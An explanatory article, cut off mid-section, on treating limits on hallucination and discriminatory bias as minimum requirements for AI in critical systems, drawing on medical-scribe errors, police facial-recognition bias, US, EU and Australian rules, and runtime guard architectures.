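# Limits on hallucination and discriminatory bias as minimum requirements for AI in critical systems

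## What the two requirements are and where they apply

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system presents as fact. Discriminatory bias is a difference in treatment, error or outcome between legally protected groups, such as racial groups or the sexes, that the task does not justify. Many laws and technical standards treat protection against these faults as a minimum requirement, which a system must meet before anyone may use it, whatever its other benefits.

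The requirement matters most in critical systems, whose failure can kill people, harm their health, or deprive them of liberty, livelihood or an essential service. Some critical systems control physical processes, such as balancing a power grid, dosing chlorine into drinking water or keeping trains apart. These usually contain a safety function, a part meant to prevent or stop physical harm, such as the relay that shuts down a turbine when it spins too fast. Other critical systems make or inform decisions about people, such as who sees a doctor first, who gets a loan or a job interview, and whom the police arrest.

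False statements can do damage both when AI is used to control physical processes and when it is used to make decisions about people. A control-room engineer who relies on an AI summary of an alarm log needs the correct pressure reading, just as a doctor needs the correct diagnosis. Bias arises mainly in decisions about people, but controlling a physical process can involve such decisions, as it would if a grid operator used a model to choose which districts lose power first.

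### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, usually at random weighted by likelihood, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, which developers adjust repeatedly during training so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in an enormous body of writing. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate well.

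No step in that loop checks the finished sentence against the facts. After "the patient has type 2", the word "diabetes" is very likely because so many medical letters continue that way, and it can remain likely even when the patient does not have the disease. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey that traces hallucination to training data, the training process and generation, describes models as absorbing statistical correlations rather than grounded facts. Many products now have the model search a record or the web before it answers, which gives it better material, but the same loop still writes the answer.

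*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a case of hallucination in a medical record. A healthy London man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, though he had never been diagnosed with diabetes. The likely source was a summary in his record by Annie, an Anima Health tool that helps general practices process incoming documents. He had recently gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left that out and described chest pain, shortness of breath and probable angina. It also recorded type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

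As a safeguard, a member of staff at the practice reviews every summary before filing it. A health service representative told Nolan that the reviewer had noticed the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. He called this a one-off human error. Another health service employee responded that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. On the representative's account, the false record was filed even though the reviewer had not shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

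### What counts as a hallucination

Three other faults look similar and need separate treatment, because they have different remedies.

An omission is a relevant fact that the output leaves out. Omissions need to be counted separately from hallucinations, because a system that wrote shorter outputs could hallucinate less while omitting more. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports both faults in AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and write the note. The audit covered 20 scribes, all of which the province had approved for purchase. Each had produced notes from the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had checked the notes. Nine scribes made things up, including blood tests that nobody had ordered and a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug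 from the one the doctor prescribed. The auditor listed the wrong drugs separately from the hallucinations, but they are hallucinations under the definition above because they are false statements presented as fact. Seventeen scribes omitted key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests. Two recordings are enough to show that these faults occur, but far too few to estimate how often they would occur in a clinic.

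An omission also counts as a hallucination when the missing word leaves a false statement. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and other conditions. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped the "null", which left a false diagnosis.

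A model can report its source accurately and still be wrong because the source is outdated. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might correctly quote a dosing guideline that the health service withdrew last year. A better model would make the same mistake, so the fix is to update the assistant's sources. A model can also reach a wrong judgement from entirely true facts. A triage tool might list every symptom correctly and still conclude that a patient who needs an ambulance can wait until Monday.

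Some sources define hallucination more broadly. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) counts faulty reasoning, decisions and diagnoses as hallucinations, and Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur include logical contradictions. A broader definition produces a higher count from the same outputs, so published rates are comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

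### How a predictive model scores

A predictive model returns a numerical score instead of text. To build one for lending, developers gather records of past loans with known outcomes and describe each borrower by features such as income, debts and years in the same job. Training assigns weights to these features so that the score is high for borrowers who defaulted and low for those who repaid. The model then uses the same weights to score new applicants, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above a threshold it has chosen.

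The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives (here, borrowers who repay) that the model wrongly flags as likely to default. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives (here, borrowers who default) that it fails to flag. For a given model, moving the threshold to lower one rate tends to raise the other.

A model's results can differ between groups for several reasons. Data on past outcomes also reflect past treatment. Arrest records, for example, depend on where the police patrolled as well as who committed crimes. A group with few examples in the data tends to get less accurate scores. A postcode can stand in for race even when the data don't record race. Groups may also differ in their base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question. In that case, even an accurate model will flag one group more often. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from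 the US standards agency NIST, sorts the sources of bias into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive, where human-cognitive bias comes from how people read and use a system's output. NIST adds that each can occur without prejudice or any intent to discriminate.

Language models pick up group differences from their training text in much the same way. A single error can involve both faults. The Ontario auditor warned that an AI scribe may misinterpret a speaker with an unfamiliar accent and so write an inaccurate note. If this happens more often to some ethnic groups than to others, the false statements are also a form of bias.

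Tests have found bias in the facial search that British police run on the Police National Database, which counts as Critical National Infrastructure. Officers can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with some 19 million custody photographs, and they run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores the similarity of each pair of faces, and a threshold can decide which faces appear on the list of candidates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 images. Some searches were for people who were not in the reference set, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. At a threshold of 0.8, these searches returned false positives 0.04% of the time for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian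 subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, with a rate of 9.9% for Black women.

At a threshold of 0.9, the false positives disappeared for every group, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches where that person was in the set, compared with almost all of them with no threshold. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

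The harm from a false match falls on someone whose photograph is already in the database. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the force admitted to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying it was based on the investigating officers' own comparison of the images. The evidence of bias is the laboratory's error rates, not this one arrest, because a false match can happen to a person of any race. In November 2026 the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for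 police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a rule neutral on its face burdens one protected group more than others without adequate justification. British and European law make a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

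Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen applications for nursing posts. If the model subtracts points because an applicant is a woman, that is disparate treatment. If it never sees the applicant's sex but subtracts points for any career break longer than six months, it may still cause disparate impact. More women than men take such breaks to care for children, so perhaps 60 of every 100 men pass the screen but only 40 of every 100 women. If nurses who have taken a long break do the job just as well, the rule is unjustified and the result is disparate impact. If a long break does predict unsafe practice, and no less burdensome check would work, the hospital has a defence.

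Deleting the field for sex prevents open disparate treatment but leaves the career-break rule in place. Adding points to women's scores would close the gap but would treat applicants differently because of their sex.

### Requirement, specification and test

A requirement states what must be true of a system. A specification defines the requirement in measurable terms, and a test checks whether a particular system meets the specification.

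One requirement might be that an AI scribe must not put false diagnoses into patients' records. A specification for that requirement might permit at most one false clinical statement in 1,000 notes, fix the mix of accents and illnesses in the test recordings, and require abstention when the scribe's confidence is too low, meaning that it declines to answer or passes the case to a person. Evaluators then run the scribe on those recordings and compare its notes with the ground truth, the reference answers they use to mark outputs right or wrong. A specification for bias must also choose a fairness measure, a formula that compares a system's outcomes or errors across groups. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

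When Ontario bought AI scribes, it let vendors make up for poor accuracy and weak bias controls with points for other things, which a minimum requirement would not allow. The province's directive on AI calls for systems that are reliable, valid and non-discriminatory. Yet the buyers' scoring scheme gave 20 of 530 points for the accuracy of the notes and 10 for controls on bias, against 159 for a vendor's presence in Ontario. Neither accuracy nor bias had its own pass mark, so, as the auditor pointed out, a bidder could score zero on both and still get the 371 points it needed for approval. Vendors had to describe their processes for addressing bias but did not have to supply test results.

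A good test result holds only for the conditions of the test. The Home Office has bought a new face-search algorithm that shows no statistically significant bias at some settings. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary, in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether the police must keep to those settings or may also use others.

### The main positions

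The debate over these requirements has four main positions. The first is that no critical system should use AI without protection against both hallucination and discriminatory bias. Some engineers and safety specialists would keep language models out of safety functions altogether. A third group would compare an AI system with the people now doing the work, and would allow an imperfect system where it does better. Critics of disparate-impact law argue that duties to prevent disparate impact make AI less accurate.

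## The view that both protections should be minimum conditions for deployment

On this view, nobody should use an AI system to diagnose patients, rank job applicants or protect a power grid until tests show that it keeps false statements and discriminatory bias within set limits. Lower costs or faster service cannot make up for a failure on either. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, defended minimum conditions for federal agencies in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Without such conditions, Anex-Ries argued, agencies have no way to check how well some of their riskiest tools work, and the public faces the resulting harm.

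### The arguments for a fixed minimum

An AI system repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. A loan officer who distrusts applicants from one district harms the applicants that officer handles, but a model with the same fault harms applicants at every branch that uses it. NIST warns that AI can increase the speed and scale of bias.

When a model repeats the same error everywhere it is used, people also lose the chance to get a correct decision elsewhere. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of the applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse a given applicant who would repay is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If all three use one model that makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 20.

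Because the average error rate is 5% in both cases, the shared model concentrates errors on the same people without adding to them. But a fault in one model is easier to find than the separate prejudices of a thousand loan officers, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once. The argument is also weaker for language models, which choose their words partly at random. A scribe that invents a blood test in one note might not do so if it processed the same recording again, although it could still have a lasting tendency to mistranscribe a particular accent. Repetition is therefore a good reason to test a model before deployment, when one round of tests can protect everyone it will later affect, but it does not justify any particular pass mark.

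Supporters also argue that the people affected can rarely protect themselves. The London man with a false diabetes diagnosis in his record found out only because he was invited to eye screening. Alvi Choudhury did not choose to take part in the face search that led to his arrest. Customers usually abandon a product that harms them, but the customers for these systems are hospitals, lenders and police forces, and the harm falls on other people. Ontario's buyers gave little weight to the accuracy of medical notes, where errors would affect patients rather than the buyers themselves.

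A critic can answer that human officials' reasoning is hidden too, and that the remedy is a right to an explanation and an appeal. Appeals help someone who knows that a decision went wrong, but they do much less about disparate impact. In the earlier example of nursing posts, each rejected woman sees only her own rejection, and calculating the gap between men and women requires the results for all applicants. Similarly, no single patient can discover that a scribe invents a symptom in one note out of 200. This seems the best argument for making institutions run tests, since the people harmed cannot run them themselves.

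Doctors, lenders and manufacturers already owe duties of care and non-discrimination. A doctor who carelessly records a false diagnosis can face a negligence claim, US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and European manufacturers must show that a medical device is safe before they sell it. Supporters conclude that a minimum requirement mostly stops institutions from escaping these duties by giving the task to software.

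The analogy with human professionals shows that a duty exists, but not how strict it should be. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and a careful doctor can make a mistake without breaching it. Taken literally, the analogy would require an AI system to do as well as a competent professional, which is close to the standard favored by people who judge AI against current human practice. Negligence and discrimination claims also usually follow the harm, whereas a minimum requirement applies before anyone uses the system. That would be new for most employers and lenders, though makers of drugs and medical devices are used to it.

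The last argument is that people can accept these requirements without settling what advanced AI will become. Someone who expects machines to surpass humans within a few years and someone who finds that absurd can agree that an AI scribe should not record angina in a man with tonsillitis. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the Trump administration had kept a significant number of the risk practices the Biden administration had set for federal agencies. FedScoop reports that Anex-Ries saw this continuity as a sign of widespread support.

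Forecasts can still affect how highly people prioritize the requirements. Someone who mainly fears AI-designed weapons might want the few capable auditors to focus on that risk instead. Someone who expects the next models to stop hallucinating might see no need for a rule, but if they are right, those models will pass and the rule will add little burden.

These arguments don't rule out letting other benefits outweigh a poor test result. The case for ruling it out is that the gains and losses fall on different people. A hospital that buys a cheap, inaccurate AI scribe keeps the savings, while a patient lives with the false record. If accuracy is one item in a total score, the hospital's savings can offset the risk to its patients. A separate pass mark prevents this, but it sometimes excludes a system that would do more good than harm. For example, a clinic with nobody on duty at night might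 be better off with a mediocre triage tool than with none.

### How far governments agree

The voluntary NIST framework, which the agency is now revising, treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness and as the base for its other characteristics. An inaccurate system is therefore undesirable even if it is secure, private and transparent. The framework's standard for bias is "fair with harmful bias managed", which is weaker than requiring that a system have no harmful bias.

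The framework partly supports both sides of the debate over setting a minimum. It says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which would mean that strength elsewhere cannot offset a failure on accuracy. But it also asks organisations to balance the characteristics against one another and says these tradeoffs depend on the values involved.

Australia's technical standard for government AI is more prescriptive. It has 148 criteria, each required or recommended. Agencies must assess how bias could affect people, manage it throughout the system's life, and test trained models for it. They must also check the system's performance against metrics set in advance and identify situations in which it should abstain from giving an output. The criteria set no maximum error rate, and each agency selects its own metrics.

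The US budget office's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), went further by requiring agencies to stop any "high-impact" use of AI that doesn't comply with its rules. A use is high-impact, with or without human oversight, when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, credit, employment, health, safety or critical infrastructure. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure and the diagnosis of patients.

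For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices. Before deployment, it must test the system under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the quality of the data, the expected benefit compared with existing processes, and plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system looks for gaps, and a named individual signs to accept the risk. The other five practices are continued monitoring, operator training, human oversight, access to human review and appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

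None of the seven practices includes a maximum error rate or a fairness measure. The memo does not cover national security systems, and it exempts small, short pilots if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer may also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or if it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to renew each waiver every year, and the agency has to publish a summary of the reasons. The first reason for a waiver would cover the night clinic, so the memo's minimum can be waived when the comparison of risks favors doing so. The second is harder to reconcile with a minimum requirement, because it lets an agency put its own convenience, at least in serious cases, ahead of the person affected by the decision.

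Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. The Department of Labor replied that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment.

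NASA had not completed an independent review of its only high-impact use, and the State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two. The Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot office assistants as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements, including testing. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant is often not the principal basis for any decision. But the agency that decides whether to reclassify a system is also the one that would otherwise have to test it.

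At least five departments neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search a database for a biometric match. The British tests that found such large differences between racial groups also involved face matching, though with different software.

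The evidence from the agencies is mostly self-reported. A completed inventory field means that an agency reports having tested a system, not that the system did well. Still, the requirement had some practical effect, because agencies withdrew systems they had already deployed.

### What the White House accord covers

Leading US AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, but to examine risks other than hallucination and discriminatory bias. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for the most capable models, known as frontier models. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an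 internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

The deadlines were set on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 the six companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held a board committee review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

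The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems as risks. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* likewise stresses models that access systems in unexpected ways. The accord does not list hallucination or discriminatory bias. An auditor could perhaps treat persistent false statements as a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to behave as the developers intend, but no company has promised to ask for that. The audits also examine developers' controls on their models, so they would not show how a scribe performs in a particular clinic or how a lender uses a score.

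The accord is not legally binding either. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written the two protections into binding law. Its AI Act sets requirements that providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) must meet before they sell high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, emergency patient triage, and safety components of water, gas and electricity supplies. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A tool can harm patients and still fall outside both annexes.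 For instance, a scribe that counts as a medical device is high-risk under Annex I only if an outside body must assess it.

Article 10 addresses bias by regulating data. Its first paragraph requires providers who train models to use training, validation and testing data that meet the article's quality criteria. The second lists what they must manage, including the data's origin, labelling, cleaning, underlying assumptions and gaps. Points (f) and (g) of that paragraph require providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

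Under paragraph 3, data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Paragraph 4 adds that data must reflect the setting in which people will use the system, so a hospital tool trained in one country may need data from a second country before a provider sells it there. Another paragraph permits the use of sensitive data to check for bias. When a system involves no model training, the last paragraph applies the criteria only to test data.

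Article 10 does not require equal error rates, or any other result, across groups. A provider could assemble representative data, take reasonable measures and still produce a model that misses illness more often in women than in men. The article also suits language models poorly, because a company that builds a hospital assistant on another developer's model may never see the training text, and nobody can remove every error from a large part of the web.

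Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Under paragraph 3, providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, so a hospital buying a system can at least see its declared accuracy.

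Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backup plans. It also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. If a model sends police to a district, officers make more arrests there, and training on those arrests then leads the model to send still more police. Providers must eliminate such effects or reduce them as far as possible. Paragraph 5 requires protection against attackers, including those who plant false examples in the training data.

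The article does not mention hallucination. A false diagnosis in a generated note presumably counts as inaccuracy, but the Act does not clearly define its terms, as aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out. It remains unclear how to measure accuracy and how much of it is enough.

The choice of measure can greatly change the result. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a tool that never flags anyone is right about 990 of them, so its provider could declare 99% accuracy even though the tool misses every case. Generated text has a similar problem. Suppose a scribe writes 50 statements in each note and makes one false statement in every ten notes. It is 99.8% accurate if the provider counts statements but 90% accurate if the provider counts notes without a false statement, and neither figure includes omissions.

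The European Commission's *Recital 74* gives some guidance on the level of accuracy, which should be appropriate to the system's intended purpose and accord with "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The standard can therefore rise as technology improves, unlike a number written into law in 2024. But the industry's best performance may come to define what is acceptable. If the best available AI scribe still invents a finding in one note out of 50, a provider can argue that this is the state of the art. The reference to purpose allows the reply that no existing scribe is good enough for a particular task, but somebody has to make that judgement.

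For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale, and public authorities can disagree later. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, reflects the difficulty of this assessment. It has a yes-or-no item for whether a provider has documented its accuracy and error rates, but deciding whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use requires a contextual assessment.

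### Late standards and the 2026 Omnibus

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. Under the Act, European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers. Even a finished standard might specify how to measure accuracy but let the provider set the required level, since one figure could hardly suit both a tumour detector and a program that sorts job applications.

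The standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than legislators expected. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment systems needed for enforcement. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the requirements for Annex III uses would have applied.

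Those requirements, including Articles 10 and 15, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. The date for AI in Annex I products is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system already on the market by the December date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring model that a provider starts selling in November 2027 and never substantially modifies could remain exempt from Articles 10 and 15 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

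The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not if it serves only purposes such as user assistance or efficiency. Orrick adds that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. An assistant that summarises a power station's alarm log could be classified either way, because it is meant to assist the user, but an engineer who trusts a wrong pressure reading in the summary could make a dangerous decision.

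Two other changes respond to complaints about overlapping rules. The Commission must ask for standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together, and it may limit duties under the Act where a product law protects people equally well. The European Parliament and Council say the amendments do not reduce protection. That may prove true of the protection the Act eventually provides, but during the delay people must rely on older laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety. Most of these laws do not require a provider to test a hiring or credit model for accuracy and bias before selling it.

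### Whether the agreement covers only the words

A sceptic could argue that these governments agree on little more than general terms. They say bias should be "managed" and accuracy "appropriate", but no government has committed itself to a numerical limit. They may agree even less on discrimination. US federal agencies must plan against "unlawful discrimination", and European providers must look for discrimination that EU law prohibits, so both rules depend on other laws for their meaning. If US law stopped treating disparate impact as unlawful, the duty in M-25-21 would shrink even if the memo's wording stayed the same.

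Supporters can reply that important safety duties have often started out without a numerical limit. Courts decided case by case what "reasonable care" required. US law requires medicines to be safe and effective, and regulators decide what that means for each drug. A general duty to test also produces the measurements needed to set a sensible limit, since nobody could have chosen a realistic error rate for scribes before someone had measured a few. General wording has also had consequences already, since the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had less reason to pull back four deployed systems if M-25-21 had only stated values.

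The reply holds for the duty to test but is weaker for the decision that follows a test, because a general word like "reliable" leaves an institution free to accept almost any result. Ontario, for example, approved AI scribes that made things up even though its directive called for reliable AI.

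## The view that language models should be kept out of safety functions

Some engineers and safety specialists would keep language models out of safety functions rather than set a hallucination limit for them. They think nobody could show that a language model hallucinates rarely enough to be trusted to decide when to shut down a turbine or stop a train. They would still let a model summarise logs or suggest repairs, as long as a simpler system keeps the equipment safe when the model is wrong.

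### The guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, issued guidance with seven partner agencies on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment works and traffic systems. The nine agencies, from seven countries, concluded that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They use "safety" to mean the prevention of physical harm.

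People who hold this view argue mainly that language models are unreliable. A hallucination gives operators false information, which can lead to unsafe conditions, damaged equipment or a halt in production. Such errors are harder to catch because a model can become less accurate as the plant changes and engineers often cannot tell why it produced a particular output. It may also respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. Operators who rely on it may miss whatever it misses and forget how to run the plant by hand.

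The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard scheme that ranks industrial systems by their distance from the physical process.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Providing data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process | Predictive models that alert operators to early signs of a fault |
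| 3 | Supervisory systems for a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. But the agencies accept small predictive models much closer to the machinery, even for maintaining a safe state. A language model at levels 4 and 5 could still mislead an engineer with a false summary.

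The guidance includes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It also wants 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The company must protect the data and log access to them, and data collection may use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and alerts must give staff enough context to act.

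The example sets no number for false alarms or missed failures, which matter most for safety. The only risk it mentions is replacing equipment too early. That is easier to accept if the model can only recommend maintenance. In a later example, the agencies give a maintenance model read-only access to plant data. They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when the AI performs badly.

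The guidance is voluntary. In announcing it, the US National Security Agency advised operators to adopt AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). The agencies recommend weighing benefits against risks for most uses and come close to an outright exclusion only for safety decisions.

### Why testing alone cannot qualify a model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing cannot establish the low error rates that the most dangerous systems need, so it could not show that a language model meets a minimum requirement for use in them. Commercial aircraft, for example, must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

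Aircraft software meets the standard because engineers also understand how it works. They identify what could go wrong and write requirements to prevent it. They show that the design meets the requirements, that the code follows the design, and that any extra code does no harm. An assurance case sets out the evidence and reasoning for each claim. Once engineers have good reason to believe the software contains no faults, a feasible amount of testing can support a much stronger conclusion than testing alone could.

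Engineers cannot yet show that a language model will behave safely in every situation, because nobody understands the billions of numbers inside it well enough. Bloomfield and Rushby mention progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider it far short of what assurance requires.

The argument therefore depends on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate in a model, which may be much less than the model has. Even if a new model hallucinated a thousand times less often than the old one, without an understanding of its design it would take just as long to prove a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

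This argument is strongest where a single failure could kill many people. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing might be enough for applications that need only modest confidence, although they say typical AI benchmarks are not valid tests of this kind. The argument could therefore exclude a language model from a turbine's shutdown system without excluding an AI scribe from a clinic. The argument also applies to the small predictive models that the nine agencies accept in local controllers, if those models alone are responsible for safety.

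### How a guard works

The alternative is to assume that the model will fail and to build safeguards around it. *GURU* (2026) traces this idea, known as the Simplex architecture, to work by Sha in 2001. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its parts: a high-performance learned controller, a monitor, a simpler verified controller, and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers.

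Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed area. Suppose a learned model flies such an aircraft around a dam at 20 metres per second, and the aircraft needs three seconds to turn back. Engineers calculate that it must start turning at least 60 metres from the boundary, then add a margin for wind and measurement error. They also build a conventional guidance system that can make the turn.

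During the flight, the model repeatedly proposes a course. A conventional navigation system measures the aircraft's position and speed without using AI. The monitor calculates whether the aircraft could follow the proposed course and still turn back in time. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise, the switch blocks it and the conventional system takes over. The model may regain control once the aircraft is well inside the area.

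The guard overrides the model whenever their commands conflict, regardless of the model's confidence or reasoning. This protects people outside the area if the model has misread a map. But the guard will also turn the aircraft back if the model steers it across the boundary to avoid a helicopter, because the guard's rule covers only the boundary. Engineers have to foresee such conflicts when they write the rule.

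Two systems in a self-driving car can disagree in a similar way. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency backup detects only an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard. If the object is a box, the car has braked unnecessarily. An intermediate safety system could reduce the number of emergency stops by treating the object as an obstruction earlier and changing lanes.

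Nuclear plants already have layers like these, though all of them use conventional software. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if it leaves those bounds. Safety depends on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns less frequent.

Guards also restrict what a model can do. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that a learned controller can operate only in conditions from which the verified controller is certain to recover. They widen this range of conditions by switching between several safe controllers. In their tests, the design kept the system safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and also when the learned controller had been trained to imitate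 examples.

In principle, a guard lets engineers replace the model without redoing the whole safety argument. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying guards violates the conditions that make this possible. A second copy of the same model would not be an adequate guard, because identical software can fail in the same way at the same time.

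*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies an independent check to language models that advise industrial plant operators. A model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor but recommend an action that breaks a procedure or comes too late. The program therefore assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. It checks whether the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the model has identified the hazard, the rules permit the action, and the predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

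Failing any of these checks disqualifies the action, whereas Ontario's buyers let a scribe's good marks elsewhere make up for inaccuracy. Recommending that staff wait, verify a reading or call someone with more authority can count as a correct answer. The program is a test for use before deployment, not a safeguard for a working plant, and its first release covers only a chemical reactor and a distillation column.

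### What perception errors did to a simulated car

The aircraft's guard works because conventional instruments can measure the aircraft's position. A car's guard needs the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians, and detecting them usually requires machine learning. If the guard uses the same faulty data about the road as the main system, it will let the same mistake through.

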